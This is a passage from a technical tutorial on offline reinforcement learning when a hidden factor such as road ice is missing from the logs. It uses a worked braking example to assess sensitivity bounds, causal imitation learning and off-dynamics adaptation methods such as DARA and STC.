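The last row of the table gives the range of possible averages without any assumption about the driver. If all 185 approaches with early braking were on slippery roads, adding the five crashes gives 190 slippery approaches in 1,000 and an average of −10.9. If all 185 were on dry roads, the average is 9.45. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that bounds of this type need no strong assumptions but can be conservative. Here the range includes 8, so it doesn't show which action is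 better.

The table is also calculated as if the logged crash rate were exact. With only five crashes in 815, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.4%. The preference flips at a Γ of 45 at the lower end and 2.5 at the upper end. A log with no late-braking crashes would be worse, because the calculation can only reweight outcomes that occurred and would return 10 points at any Γ. If a driver braked late on only 0.5% of slippery approaches, a log like this would contain no crash about 60% of the time. Kausik and colleagues describe a version of their bound that first puts a confidence interval around the logged transition probabilities, which would help.

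### Justifying a value of Γ

We cannot determine Γ from the log, because Γ describes how the driver responded to something the log omits. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an evaluator can trust the estimate despite confounding if the range of values is narrow, and should collect more data if it is wide. This rule holds only if Γ is large enough. At Γ = 2, the range for the value of late braking in our example is 9.2 to 9.4, which is very narrow but misses the true value by 10 points.

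The values of Γ in published experiments are also not a safe guide. Bruns-Smith tries values from 1.1 to 10, which he calls barely and highly confounded. The braking driver's Γ of 84 is far above that range. The numbers in the braking example are invented, but the reason for such a high value is realistic: drivers who can see ice and know what it does will nearly always respond to it. A driver who never braked late on ice would have an infinite Γ, so careful drivers need the widest bounds, even though their logs look safest.

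Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing Γ with people who know how the decisions were made, such as doctors in a medical study. They also suggest finding the Γ at which the conclusion changes, which they call the *design sensitivity*. The second approach seems better for driving, because it only requires knowing whether the true Γ exceeds 12, not establishing that it is 84.

Few drivers could judge an odds ratio, but it can be restated as a rate of late braking. If the driver brakes late on 81.5% of all approaches, a Γ of 11.6 means braking late on about 28% of slippery ones. Drivers who can see that the road is slippery would almost certainly brake late less often than that, in which case the log is not good evidence for preferring late braking.

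Another option is to estimate the share of slippery approaches from weather records. Suppose crashes happen only on slippery roads and late braking there always causes one. If the driver braked late on 28% of slippery approaches, five crashes imply about 18 such approaches, or 1.8% of the log, which is the break-even share from the worked example. If the records show that 10% of approaches were slippery, the driver braked late on only 5 of 100 such approaches, which gives the Γ of 84. A third option is to fit grip sensors to a few cars and measure how the drivers respond, although drivers who know about the sensors may behave differently.

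Bruns-Smith narrows his bounds further with a second limit, Δ, on how strongly the hidden factor affects the outcome. In a small grid-navigation task, a Δ of 2 was enough to show that the new policy beat the old one at every Γ he tried. Without the second limit, the guarantee failed before Γ reached 3. The limit doesn't help with ice in our example, where late braking never causes a crash on a dry road and always does on a slippery one, because no finite Δ describes that effect.

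### Why one confounded decision is easier than ten

A hidden factor's small influences add up when it affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example where the actions have no effect. A hidden coin toss decides whether the episode ends well. At each step, the logging policy is slightly more likely to choose one action if the coin is heads and the other if it is tails.

With Γ = 2 on their scale, the lean is only 59% against 41%, but after ten steps, an episode with the first action at every step is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to end well as badly. An evaluator would estimate a success rate of 97% for always taking this action and 3% for never taking it. The true rate is 50% for both, and more data would not correct the error.

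If the hidden factor influenced only one decision, and the evaluator knows which, the distortion does not multiply from step to step. Finding the worst case is then a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably. With several confounded decisions, the problem is not convex because the unknown ratios multiply each other.

The main test in that work is a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors decide whether to give antibiotics when the patient arrives, partly based on unrecorded information, and then follow standard procedures for up to four more steps. The simulated doctors had a Γ of 5. The new method showed that giving antibiotics immediately was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a naive bound could no longer show this at 1.75.

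Some driving decisions might fit this pattern, such as a dispatcher's choice of route after checking the forecast. Ordinary braking doesn't, because a driver who can see or feel ice can respond to it at every stop.

### Fresh draws and lasting ice

Many of these methods also assume that the hidden factor changes at random at each step. Bruns-Smith assumes this for his bounds, and *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) builds on a similar assumption. The assumption might hold for a patch of oil but not for ice that lasts all morning.

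The method for one confounded decision allows the factor to persist, but its bounds are then very wide. Bruns-Smith compared the two approaches with confounding in the first step only. In the grid task, the new policy was worth −0.36 without confounding and the old one about −0.50. His bound for the new policy was −0.41, still above the old policy's value, while the method that allows persistence gave −2.39. The two methods define Γ differently, which explains part of the gap, but with equal values of Γ the wider bound was still unusable on that task.

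In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) calculate bounds on long-run average reward under a condition they call memoryless, which they say also covers a hidden factor that stays fixed for each individual. The condition requires that, for each recorded state, a change of policy alters how often the state occurs by the same proportion whatever the value of the hidden factor. Lasting ice can violate this condition. In the two-stop example, cars on dry roads always reach the second stop, while cars on slippery roads reach it half the time under the coin-tossing driver and never under a policy that always brakes late. The example concerns a short trip rather than a long-run average, but it is a reason to be careful with the claim that the condition covers fixed factors. Bruns-Smith treats the condition as equivalent to drawing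 the hidden factor afresh at each step.

A lower bound that wrongly assumes fresh draws can exceed the true value. The policy that brakes early and then late has a true value of 7. The coin-tossing driver ignores the surface, so the correct Γ is 1, and at Γ = 1 the lower bound is the FQE estimate of 12.2. The evaluator would have to assume a Γ of 2.8 to bring the bound down to 7.

For a factor that stays fixed for the whole trip, Kausik and colleagues propose grouping entire trips by how the vehicle responded. The evaluator then estimates the policy's value within each group and averages the results, weighted by group size. They tested the method on simulated sepsis patients whose records hid whether they had diabetes, and it did much better than methods that ignored the hidden condition. The method needs long trips, and some action that occurs reasonably often under every condition must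 produce visibly different responses from one condition to another. If every stop in a log is gentle, dry and icy trips will look alike and the grouping will fail.

### A different share of slippery roads

Sensitivity bounds apply only to the roads that produced the logs. In the colder town, where 40% of approaches are slippery, always braking late is worth −34. No value of Γ gives a bound that low, because the worst case is −10.9 even with no limit on the driver's behavior. Raising Γ allows for more slippery approaches hidden among the early stops in the log, but not for different road conditions next winter or in another town.

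That needs a range of its own. The grouping method suggests how to use one, because it writes the value of a policy as

V = Σ_u P(u) · V(u),

where V(u) is the value on one type of road and P(u) is that type's share. The evaluator can keep the V(u) and replace the shares. Suppose that weather records for the new town put the slippery share between 5% and 40%, depending on the month. Late braking is then worth between 4.5 and −34, and early braking is worth 8 throughout.

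For braking, physics supplies most of V(u), because the stopping distances show which approaches end in a crash. More complicated manoeuvres would leave V(u) uncertain too, and the evaluator would have to vary both at once. (Bruns-Smith's method has a setting for the probability of the hidden factor, which made little difference in his tests. It describes the logged roads, so changing it does not represent a move to a colder town.)

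### What to add to the logs, and what to look for

Better records reduce the need for all these assumptions. Most of the useful ones are signals that cars already produce or that road authorities already keep:

- Wheel speeds, brake pressure and measured deceleration, sampled often enough to calculate slip.
- Activations of anti-lock brakes, traction control and stability control. Only those from before a decision can help to explain it, since an activation during the stop depends partly on how hard the driver braked.
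- Wiper speed and outside air temperature, which the Volvo fleet in Gothenburg recorded, along with tyre type and age.
- The time and position of each approach, so that an engineer can match it to rain, snow and road-surface temperature at the nearest weather station, and to records of salting and ploughing.
- Ice warnings and forecasts that the driver received.

These are still proxies, because a weather station may be several kilometres away and a bridge can freeze while the road on either side stays wet.

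Some patterns in a log suggest that a factor is missing even before anyone adds new records:

- Drivers in the same recorded state make different choices, and those choices cluster by morning, season or stretch of road.
- Outcomes differ more than the physics allows. A car that braked fully 35 m before the obstacle and still hit it was probably not on a dry road. With a full speed trace, an engineer could work out that μ was about 0.3.
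- The estimated value of an action changes sharply when the evaluator adds a proxy, for instance by separating approaches above and below freezing.
- Earlier events in a trip help to predict later outcomes, even after accounting for the present state and action.

The last pattern violates the Markov assumption, which statisticians can test formally. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and Song, 2020) presents a test that assumes no particular form for the data's distribution. Adding past observations to the state may restore the assumption, as in the two-stop example. If no fixed number of past observations is enough, *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends methods designed for partly hidden states.

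*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) tries to measure how seriously observations violate the Markov property. A model first predicts the next observation from the present one and the action, and the score is the share of the remaining error that history removes. Mysore added noise that persisted from step to step and checked whether the score rose as the noise became more persistent. The score rose reliably in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm and fell in 8. The failures were mainly in tasks with few recorded variables, where the first model had already picked up the signal. A log of speed, distance and braking point also has few variables, so a low score on it would be weak evidence that no variable is missing.

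Even a perfect test of this kind detects persistence, which is separate from confounding. It would flag the two-stop log even though that log has no confounding, and it would find nothing in the main braking log, where each approach has only one decision and so no history to examine.

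## Imitating drivers who could feel the road

So far the learner has had a score for every outcome. But many driving logs have no scores, and it is hard to define exactly what makes driving good, so engineers often train a policy to copy a good driver. The simplest way is *behavioural cloning*, in which the policy learns to predict the logged action from the logged observation, then takes the action it predicts.

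In the braking example, every approach appears in the log as a car at 20 m/s with an obstacle ahead. A model that copies the driver can therefore learn only that the driver braked late 815 times in 1,000. If it always brakes late, the more common action, it crashes on all 100 slippery approaches. If it brakes late at random 81.5% of the time, it matches the driver's overall rate but not the roads on which the driver braked late, so it crashes on about 82 of the 1,000 approaches and averages 0.7 points. The driver crashed five times and averaged 9.1.

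Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, describe the same failure on a motorway. Drone footage of the traffic doesn't show indicator lights. When a car in the slower lane signals, the driver behind slows down to let it in. In the footage, this driver sometimes slows down and sometimes speeds up for no visible reason, so an imitator does both at random and eventually speeds up just as the other car pulls out.

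If engineers know how the recorded signal relates to what the driver perceived, they can sometimes use Etesami and Geiger's method to work back to the driver's rule. Suppose the braking log also contains a cold-road alarm that goes off on 80% of slippery approaches and 5% of dry ones, whatever the driver does. (These numbers are invented too.) Then

P(late, alarm) = 0.8 · P(late, slippery) + 0.05 · P(late, dry)

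P(late, no alarm) = 0.2 · P(late, slippery) + 0.95 · P(late, dry).

The left-hand sides of the equations, 0.0445 and 0.7705, come from the log. Solving gives 0.005 and 0.81, or five late stops on slippery roads and 810 on dry ones, a split the log did not record. Repeating the calculation for early stops shows that the driver brakes late on 5% of slippery approaches and 90% of dry ones. But with only 1,000 approaches, the estimate of five late stops has a standard error of about nine.

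When the recorded signal has fewer possible values than what the driver perceived, the equations have many solutions, and Etesami and Geiger's algorithm returns all of them. In their simulated driving test, the record contained only a noisy speed, so they singled out one rule by adding an assumption about how drivers respond to an indicator light. Even a perfectly recovered rule is useful only to a car that can sense grip, because the rule depends on whether the road is slippery.

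### When a copy can match the driver

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, ask when an imitator can match the demonstrator's average performance even though the two observe different things. They work from a *causal diagram*, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For a single action, the imitator needs a set of variables, all observed before it acts, that blocks every connection between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect. Ice creates a connection that must be blocked, because it makes the driver brake early and also lengthens the stop.

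If the driver judges the road only by sight, from snow and glare that the car's camera also records, then the road's slipperiness, μ, affects the driver's braking only through what the image shows. A policy that brakes late as often as the driver did for each kind of image will perform as well as the driver, mistakes included, even though neither knows μ. But if the driver also feels the steering go light, μ affects the braking through something the camera doesn't record, and a policy that copies the driver from images is not guaranteed to perform as well.

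Kumor and colleagues use car horns as an example. The human driver can hear a horn, but the imitator has no microphone. Whether the horn sounds depends on the positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side. With cameras facing all of these cars, the imitator can work out when the horn would sound and get a perfect score of 1. Without the side camera, every policy scores 0.5, no better than tossing a coin.

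In a sequence of actions, a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier one. For example, a driver might hear an ice forecast and plan to brake early, while the car records the road's grip just before the braking point. An imitator that did not hear the forecast cannot copy the plan, but this does no harm if the plan affects the outcome only through the actual braking, which the imitator can copy from the recorded grip. The imitator should ignore its own earlier plan because that plan was a guess.

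Kumor and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In the diagram where a later action can repair an earlier one, the average gap between their method's performance and the expert's was 0.04%. The gap was 0.26% when copying used all the observed variables and 0.27% when it used only the variables the expert had used. Using more variables can also make imitation worse, as in another diagram where using all the observed ones raised the error from 0.04% to 0.13%. Where imitation was impossible, the usual methods still returned a policy, with no indication that it was wrong.

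These average errors are small, probably because a hidden factor seldom matters much in a model drawn at random. The criterion also depends on the diagram being correct. "Not imitable" only means that no policy is guaranteed to match the expert in every world that fits the diagram. The braking driver isn't imitable, but always braking early would still earn 8 points, compared with the driver's 9.1. A copier would not find that policy, because the driver braked early on only 18.5% of approaches.

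### Different rules that fit the same log

In Tennenholtz and colleagues' 2021 paper on latent confounders, the imitator can observe online the hidden factor that the expert's log omits, as if it had a grip sensor. It can also act in the environment and see where its actions lead, but it receives no rewards. The expert always acts optimally, and the hidden factor stays fixed throughout each episode. The factor's distribution may differ between the log (ρ_e) and online use (ρ_o).

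They compare policies by how often each one leads to each combination of state and action, which they write d(s,a), with later steps counting for less. The policies that fit the log make up the *ambiguity set*:

Υ = {deterministic π′ : d(s,a) for π′ under ρ_o equals d(s,a) for the expert under ρ_e, for all s and a}.

When the two distributions are the same, nobody can narrow this set further without knowing the rewards. For any policy in it, some reward function makes that policy the best, such as one that gives a point for every action the policy would take.

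Passengers' preferences can make the ambiguity severe. Suppose hurried passengers want late braking and nervous ones want early braking, all on dry roads. The log shows 70% late stops and 30% early ones, but not who was in the car. Perhaps 70% of the passengers were hurried and the driver gave everyone what they wanted. Or perhaps 70% were nervous and the driver did the opposite of what each passenger wanted. A new car that can recognise each type of passenger still can't tell from the log which rule to follow, and the wrong one displeases every passenger.

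The paper's Theorem 2 covers this situation. If the hidden factor does not affect the transitions and has at least as many values as there are actions, there are always two policies that could have produced the same log under different distributions of the factor. Each is the best policy under one reward function and the worst under another. A car that picks one of the two at random for each trip would choose the better one on half its trips, on average.

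Grip is different because it changes what happens after the action. A car that reverses the expert's rule, braking early on dry roads and late on ice, will crash, and the log of an expert who always chose correctly contains no crashes. The imitator can therefore rule out the reversed rule by trying it, preferably in a simulator. The reward also doesn't need to depend on grip, since the record shows whether the car stopped or crashed.

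By Theorem 3, every policy in the ambiguity set is optimal if the reward does not depend on the hidden factor and every condition found online also occurs in the log. Part of the reason is that when the reward depends only on the state and action, two policies that produce each state-action pair equally often earn the same average reward. An imitator that matches the frequencies in the log therefore earns the same average reward online as the expert earned in the log.

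That amount is the best possible online if the mix of roads stays the same, but it may not be if the mix changes. Suppose the log comes from a place where 40% of approaches are slippery. An expert who always chooses correctly brakes late 60% of the time and averages 9.2 points. The new car works where 60% of approaches are on dry roads by day, 30% on dry roads at night and 10% on slippery roads, and the log includes all three conditions. If the car brakes late only on dry roads by day, it also brakes late 60% of the time and never crashes, so it matches the log exactly and earns 9.2. It would earn 9.8 if it also braked late on dry roads at night.

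This is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The published proof shows that the matching policy earns as much online as the best policy could earn on the logged mix. It then treats the matching policy as optimal for the logged mix, which doesn't follow when the online mix is different.

A change in the other direction can leave the set empty. If 10% of approaches in the log are slippery, the same expert brakes late on 90% of all approaches. Where 40% are slippery, no policy can brake late that often without crashing, so none matches the log and the theorem is uninformative.

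The practical result may still hold in many tasks. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid a mine on a 15 × 15 grid. The expert's log omitted the positions of the walls, which affect movement but not reward. The imitator's results changed little when the distribution of walls online differed from the one in the log.

A car with no grip sensor loses most of this. It has to treat dry and slippery roads alike, so it will sometimes crash if it ever brakes late, and no policy available to it matches the expert's log. If it also cannot try things out, it never experiences the crashes that would reveal the mismatch, and the log alone would leave it with the 81.5% it started from.

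Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest that an agent with the sensor could learn online to recognise the hidden condition from the course of an episode, and could then label the old records, provided that the mix of conditions has not changed too much. For example, an engineer might identify icy trips in old logs from the way the cars slowed down. But in our log, early stops look identical on both surfaces, and they account for 95 of the 100 slippery approaches.

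### Patients, recommendations and reweighted trips

The main experiments simulate robots that help disabled people with feeding, drinking, bathing and dressing. The hidden factors are the patient's sex, size, impairment and preferences about how the robot touches them. In one of the shifted populations, the share of patients with a tremor rises from 20% to 70%. Tennenholtz and colleagues mixed such populations into the expert's data at two strengths, 0.3 and 0.8, and ran each setting five times. The shift strongly affected success in feeding, drinking and dressing.

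The recommender experiment at first used no reward. The imitator copied 100 expert sessions with simulated users, and the log omitted the 20 features that described each user. When the online users came from the same distribution as those in the log, the imitator reached an optimal score. Its real score fell as the two distributions moved apart, and it learned a catastrophic policy when one was the mirror image of the other. It still appeared to be doing very well when measured by how closely it matched the expert, so an engineer who watched only that measure would have missed the failure.

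Their remedy, *corrective trajectory sampling*, needs a reward online. The agent earns the real reward plus a bonus for behaving like the expert, and the method adjusts which expert episodes count towards the bonus:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it produces.
2. Search for weights on the expert's episodes that bring the weighted log as close as possible to that record.
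3. Compute the bonus from the weighted log and update the policy.

The method reweights whole episodes because the hidden factor is constant within each one. If 10% of the logged trips are icy but 40% will be icy in actual use, the ideal weights are 4 for each icy trip and 2/3 for each dry one. The trips don't need to be labeled as icy or dry, but the search can find those weights only if the two kinds differ in the recorded data.

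In all four care tasks, using the expert data, with or without the correction, led to better policies than learning from rewards alone. The results suggest that the correction can help further. Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove that a version of the method converges, but they leave open whether the expert data makes learning faster in general.

### CausIL and the driver's commonest action

CausIL, the method in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, learns from logs alone, without rewards or trial runs. In its friction example, S_t is the car's recorded state at time t, such as its speed and distance to obstacles. The hidden friction is U_t, and W_t is a proxy for it, such as temperature or wheel slip. The expert chooses the action A_t based on the current state and the friction a moment earlier, U_{t−1}.

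Behavioural cloning can use such a log to choose the expert's most likely action given only the current state, P(a|s), or given the previous state and the proxy as well. The choice matters when conditions change. Drivers slow down on ice, so records of cars at 20 m/s come disproportionately from dry roads, and a policy that uses only the current state inherits that bias. A policy that also uses the proxy depends on the proxy continuing to work as it did in the log.

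CausIL asks how often the expert would choose each action if every car were put in state s, whatever the road:

P(a|do(s)) = Σ_u ν(a|s,u) · P(u),

where ν is the expert's rule, as before, and P(u) is the overall mix of friction levels. The policy then takes the action with the highest frequency. A recalibrated sensor does not change this target, and neither does a change in how drivers adapt their speed. It still depends on P(u), though, so it can change if ice becomes more common.

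Since nobody recorded u, CausIL needs two indirect signs of it: the proxy, which here is the cold-road alarm, and the car's previous state. Suppose 40% of all approaches are slippery, but few of those at 20 m/s are, because drivers slow down on slippery roads. Among cars now at 20 m/s, those that were going faster a moment ago set off the alarm 8.75% of the time and brake late 85.75% of the time. For the others, the figures are 27.5% and 64.5%. A straight line through these two points converts any alarm rate into a rate of late braking. The alarm rate over all approaches is 35%, which converts to 56% late braking. This is the frequency in the formula, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how many approaches were slippery.

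With more than two levels of friction, a matrix inversion replaces the straight line, as in the evaluation method that uses earlier and later observations:

P(A|do(s)) = P(A|Z,s) · P(W|Z,s)⁻¹ · P(W),

where Z is the previous state and W the proxy. For continuous measurements, a fitted function takes the place of the matrices. The method needs several conditions, and driving puts some of them in doubt:

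- The matrix must be invertible, as in the evaluation method.
- At a given level of friction, the proxy must be unrelated to the previous and current states. Temperature might satisfy this. Wheel slip, one of the proxies in the paper's own illustration, probably doesn't, because hard braking increases slip and also changes the speed.
- Every recorded state must be possible at every level of friction. No car holds the 50-metre curve at 50 km/h on snow, so the condition fails there.
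- The previous state must affect the expert's action only through the current state and the friction.

The test on real data uses hourly records of intensive-care patients from a 2019 public challenge. Six vital signs form the state, and blood lactate, split into low and high, is the hidden factor. The records contain no treatment decisions, so a fixed rule generated the "expert" actions, at three levels of support. A noisy three-valued proxy stood in for lactate.

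The researchers then changed the test data in two ways. They reversed the relation between the proxy and lactate, as if an ice alarm now went off mostly on dry roads. Separately, they kept only patients whose lactate was in the top 10% and who had spent at least 12 hours in intensive care. In the plotted results, CausIL had lower errors than both kinds of cloning and stayed stable under both changes, while cloning with the proxy became much worse when the proxy was reversed. The theory requires P(u) to stay roughly constant, but selecting high-lactate patients changes it, so CausIL's good result on those patients does not follow from the theory. Completely reversing the proxy is also a very severe test of a policy that relies on it.

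The error in these tests is twice the share of decisions in which the policy and the expert differ. On the braking log, always braking late has an error of 0.37 and always braking early has an error of 1.63. Always braking late therefore scores much better, even though it crashes on every slippery road.

CausIL's target has the same weakness, because it depends only on how often the driver chose each action and not on what happens when the choice is wrong. Where 10% of approaches are slippery, the driver brakes late on 81.5% of all approaches. Where 40% are slippery, the driver brakes late on 56%, so the target is to brake late in both places. This stability is intended, but the target's value falls from −1 to −34. The target switches to early braking only when more than 47% of approaches are slippery, although late braking stops being worthwhile at 1.8%.

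CausIL also leaves useful information unused. It needs the alarm to compute its target, but the finished policy acts on the current state alone. Behavioural cloning with the alarm as an input would brake early whenever the alarm went off, because the driver braked late on only 36% of those approaches, and would average 7.6 points. If a new car's alarm caught only 20% of slippery roads instead of 80%, the average would fall to 1.1, which is still better than −1.

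### When the imitator treats its own actions as evidence

Many imitators base each action on a long history that includes past actions. In the log, those actions carry information about how slippery the road was, because the driver could perceive it. When the imitator drives, the past actions are its own, chosen without that information, and it can make mistakes by treating them as if the driver had chosen them.

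Suppose the car decides whether to brake 80 m before the obstacle and again at 72 m, which still leaves room for the 68 m it needs to stop on a slippery road. In the log, only 5 of the 815 cars that had not braked at 80 m were on slippery roads. If the imitator doesn't brake at 80 m, its history at 72 m looks like those 815 cases, so it estimates a 0.6% chance that the road is slippery and again doesn't brake. The true chance is still 10%, because its decision at 80 m did not depend on the surface.

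The imitator can also mistake a dry road for an icy one. On a trip where the surface stays the same, an imitator that happens to brake early at the first stop will put the chance of ice at 51%. If it brakes early again, that rises to 91%, and it may then brake early for the rest of a dry morning. Early stops look the same on both surfaces, so all of this confidence comes from its own choices.

The mistake is in how the imitator updates its *belief*, its current probability distribution over the hidden factor. Reading a history as though the expert had produced it gives

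P(u|history) ∝ P(u) · Π ν(a_t|s_t,u) · P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,u).

The ν terms account for what the expert's choices reveal about the road. When the imitator made the choices, they should go:

P(u|history) ∝ P(u) · Π P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,u).

This treats each past action as an intervention, like do(a) in the worked example, so the belief stays at 10% after two early stops. The outcomes of actions still update the belief through the transition probabilities. For example, if a car brakes late and stops in time, the road must be dry.

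*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* credits Ortega and colleagues (2021) with showing that sequence models make this mistake. It describes both Swamy and colleagues (2022) and Vuorio and colleagues as correcting it by treating past actions as interventions, with help from an expert who can answer questions during training. In DAgger, a well-known way to question the expert, the imitator drives, the expert says what they would have done in each situation, and the imitator trains on the answers.

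In the braking example, the expert's answers would come from cars that had passed 80 m because the imitator chose to. One in ten of those cars would be on a slippery road, where the expert would nearly always say "brake now". The learner would then find that not having braked doesn't mean the road is dry. But "carry on" would still be the most common answer, so an imitator that follows the majority would keep going at 72 m, because even with the right belief about the road it doesn't take into account how bad a crash would be.

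The expert also has to know the grip while someone else is driving. An expert who answers later from video sees only what the camera recorded, so the answers will lack the same information as the original log. An expert in the passenger seat can feel the car slide, but only after the imitator has braked hard enough to cause it.

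## Learning a policy from logs gathered under different conditions

A learner with rewards can weigh a crash against a short delay, unlike an imitator that follows the driver's most common action. If the learner knew that 10% of approaches were slippery, it would brake early, because late braking is worthwhile only when that share is below 1.8%. But it has to estimate the share from the log, and the estimate from our log is only 0.6%. If the log also comes from milder roads than those where the policy will be used, the estimate will be even less accurate.

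Papers on this problem call the conditions under which the logs were gathered the *source* and the conditions under which the policy will be used the *target*. Most of them assume a large source log and a small target log. They also assume that the source and target have the same states, actions and rewards, and differ only in their transition probabilities.

### Why caution about rare actions does not help

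Offline methods usually guard against bad estimates either by penalising the policy for departing from the logging driver's behaviour or by lowering the estimated value of actions that the log seldom contains. Both are reasonable remedies for coverage shift. But Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022) point out in *DARA* that both methods depend only on how familiar a state and action are, and ignore whether the same next state would follow in the target environment.

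In the worked example, lowering the value of rare actions did little, because late braking was the commonest action in the log. Keeping the policy close to a driver who braked late 81.5% of the time is worse. Suppose the learner maximises the average value minus α times the KL divergence from the driver's rule. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

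ν(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/α),

where ν is the driver's rule and Q(s,a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. Now give the learner the correct values, −1 for late braking and 8 for early. If α is above about 6.1, the policy still brakes late more than half the time. The penalty would push even a well-informed learner towards the dangerous action.

Other methods learn a model of the physics and penalise states where the model is uncertain, but they fail for a similar reason. A model trained on a million stops on dry roads very confidently predicts the dry stopping distance, even when the road is slippery. Liu and colleagues note that more source data does not reduce the model's error in the target environment.

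### DARA: correcting the reward

DARA compares whole transitions, including the next state. For each source record, it replaces the reward r with

r − η · log[P_source(s′|s,a) / P_target(s′|s,a)],

where η sets the strength of the correction. A transition that is likely in the source but unlikely in the target loses reward.

Estimating the two probabilities directly is hard, so DARA trains two classifiers to guess which log a record came from, an idea it takes from online work by Eysenbach and colleagues (2021):

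1. The first classifier receives the state, the action and the next state. By Bayes' rule, its odds of "source" against "target" depend on the sizes of the two logs, on how often each contains this state and action, and on the ratio of transition probabilities.
2. The second receives only the state and the action, so its odds contain the first two influences but not the third.
3. Dividing the first odds by the second leaves the ratio of transition probabilities. Its logarithm, times η, comes off the reward.
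4. Any ordinary offline method can then learn from both logs together.

The second classifier is needed because the source log may contain more late braking simply because its driver liked to brake late.

Suppose the target road is always slippery, with μ = 0.3. In the source log, a car brakes fully at 20 m/s on a dry road and slows to 12.2 m/s in one second. On the slippery road, it would slow only to 17.1 m/s. The first classifier assigns the record to the source with near certainty, while the second cannot distinguish the two logs, provided that both contain full braking at 20 m/s. The record therefore gets a large penalty. A gentle stop looks the same in both logs and keeps its reward, so early braking becomes the better choice.

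DARA is less convincing when the target mixes slippery and non-slippery roads. Its derivation assumes that the state and action determine the next state exactly, which is false when grip is hidden. In the colder town, where 40% of approaches are slippery, a car that always brakes late stops 60% of the time and crashes 40% of the time. Even if the classifiers estimated these probabilities exactly, each successful late stop in our log would lose only log(0.994/0.6) ≈ 0.5η points, and each logged crash would gain 4.2η points because crashes are more common in the target. The average value of late braking would fall by about 0.48η, so with η = 1 the estimate would still be 8.8, while the true value is −34. An η above 2.8 would reverse the choice, but the estimated value would still be wrong.

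DARA also does not correct for confounding, because it compares one log with another. If the same driver had recorded the colder town, that log would show 540 late stops and 20 late crashes, and the penalty on a late stop would shrink to 0.03η. The driver's knowledge of the ice would affect both logs, so comparing them would hide most of the danger.

Results in this field are usually given as a *normalised score*,

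100 × (J − J_random)/(J_expert − J_random),

where J is the total reward of the learned policy and the other two terms are the totals of a random policy and an expert one. A random policy therefore scores 0 and an expert 100.

Liu and colleagues cut the target data for simulated robots to a tenth and added a full-sized source dataset from robots with a different body mass. On logs from a one-legged hopper that mixed mediocre and expert runs, conservative Q-learning scored 98.7 with all the target data and 59.7 with a tenth of it. Adding the source data uncorrected lowered the score to 53.6, while adding it with DARA's correction raised it to 99.7. On mediocre logs from a two-legged walker, the uncorrected source data raised the score from 42.9 to 80.0, and DARA added less than 2 points. On logs from a hopper's training history, the score was 48.6 with all the target data and 9.6 with a tenth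 of it. Adding the source data lowered it to 1.4 without DARA and 3.7 with it.

DARA also includes a test with a real four-legged robot on stairs. The real robot's logs contained no rewards, but DARA doesn't need rewards from the target environment. With mediocre source logs, the robot's average distance per episode rose from 0.85 to 1.35.

### Selective transition correction: changing the action

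Penalizing a source record discourages its use but doesn't make it more accurate. In *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction*, Yan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) instead try to turn source records into target records. Their method, STC, keeps each record's two states and changes the action between them.

The method trains three models on the target log. An inverse model predicts the action that led from one state to the next. A reward model estimates how the reward changes with the action. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and is used as a check.

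Suppose the new car's brakes are 20% weaker. An old record shows the pedal at 40% and a certain loss of speed. The inverse model should work out that the new car needs the pedal at 50% for the same result, so STC changes 40% to 50% and adjusts the reward to suit. It then uses the forward model to calculate how badly the old and new actions explain the recorded next state, and accepts the change only if

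error with the new action < λ × error with the old action.

If the change fails this test, the original record stays in the training data.

Yan and colleagues call the test conservative, but they set λ to either 1 or 5 in their experiments, and at 5 a correction can pass even when it fits the target considerably worse than the original. The forward and inverse models also learn from the same small target log, so they may be wrong in the same places.

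STC has a more basic difficulty with grip, because it changes the logged action but leaves the logged outcome as it was. On a road with μ = 0.3, no pedal position will slow a car from 20 to 12.2 m/s in one second. The inverse model will still return some action, and whether or not STC accepts it, the car in the log still slows down in time. STC therefore suits weak brakes better than ice.

Yan and colleagues test STC with friction halved and only 5,000 target transitions. Its scores over 12 combinations of robot and data quality totaled 675.6. Pooling the two logs and training on them with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline method, gave 636.9 when the individual results are summed. Half of that 39-point gain comes from one hopper task in which STC's score had a standard deviation of 26 points. On one ant task, STC scored 45.7 against 59.3 for pooling. Yan and colleagues suggest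 that halving friction may not change the dynamics much, since all the methods scored similarly. STC's advantage over pooling was much larger when they changed gravity or body shape, at 1,045.2 against 677.6.

DARA scored 635.7 on the friction tasks, no better than pooling. Yan and colleagues think 5,000 transitions may be too few to train its classifiers. They also set η to 0.1, because larger values often made results worse, and limited the log-ratio to between −10 and 10. In our example, if each approach is one record, those settings could lower the reward for a late stop by at most 1 point, from 10 to 9. Anyone using DARA therefore has to match η to the size of the rewards.

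### LoDADA: comparing similar outcomes

Two environments can agree in some situations and differ in others. A dry road and an icy one are much the same for a car that is cruising and very different for one that is braking hard. Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this to decide which source records to keep. Their method, LoDADA, works as follows:

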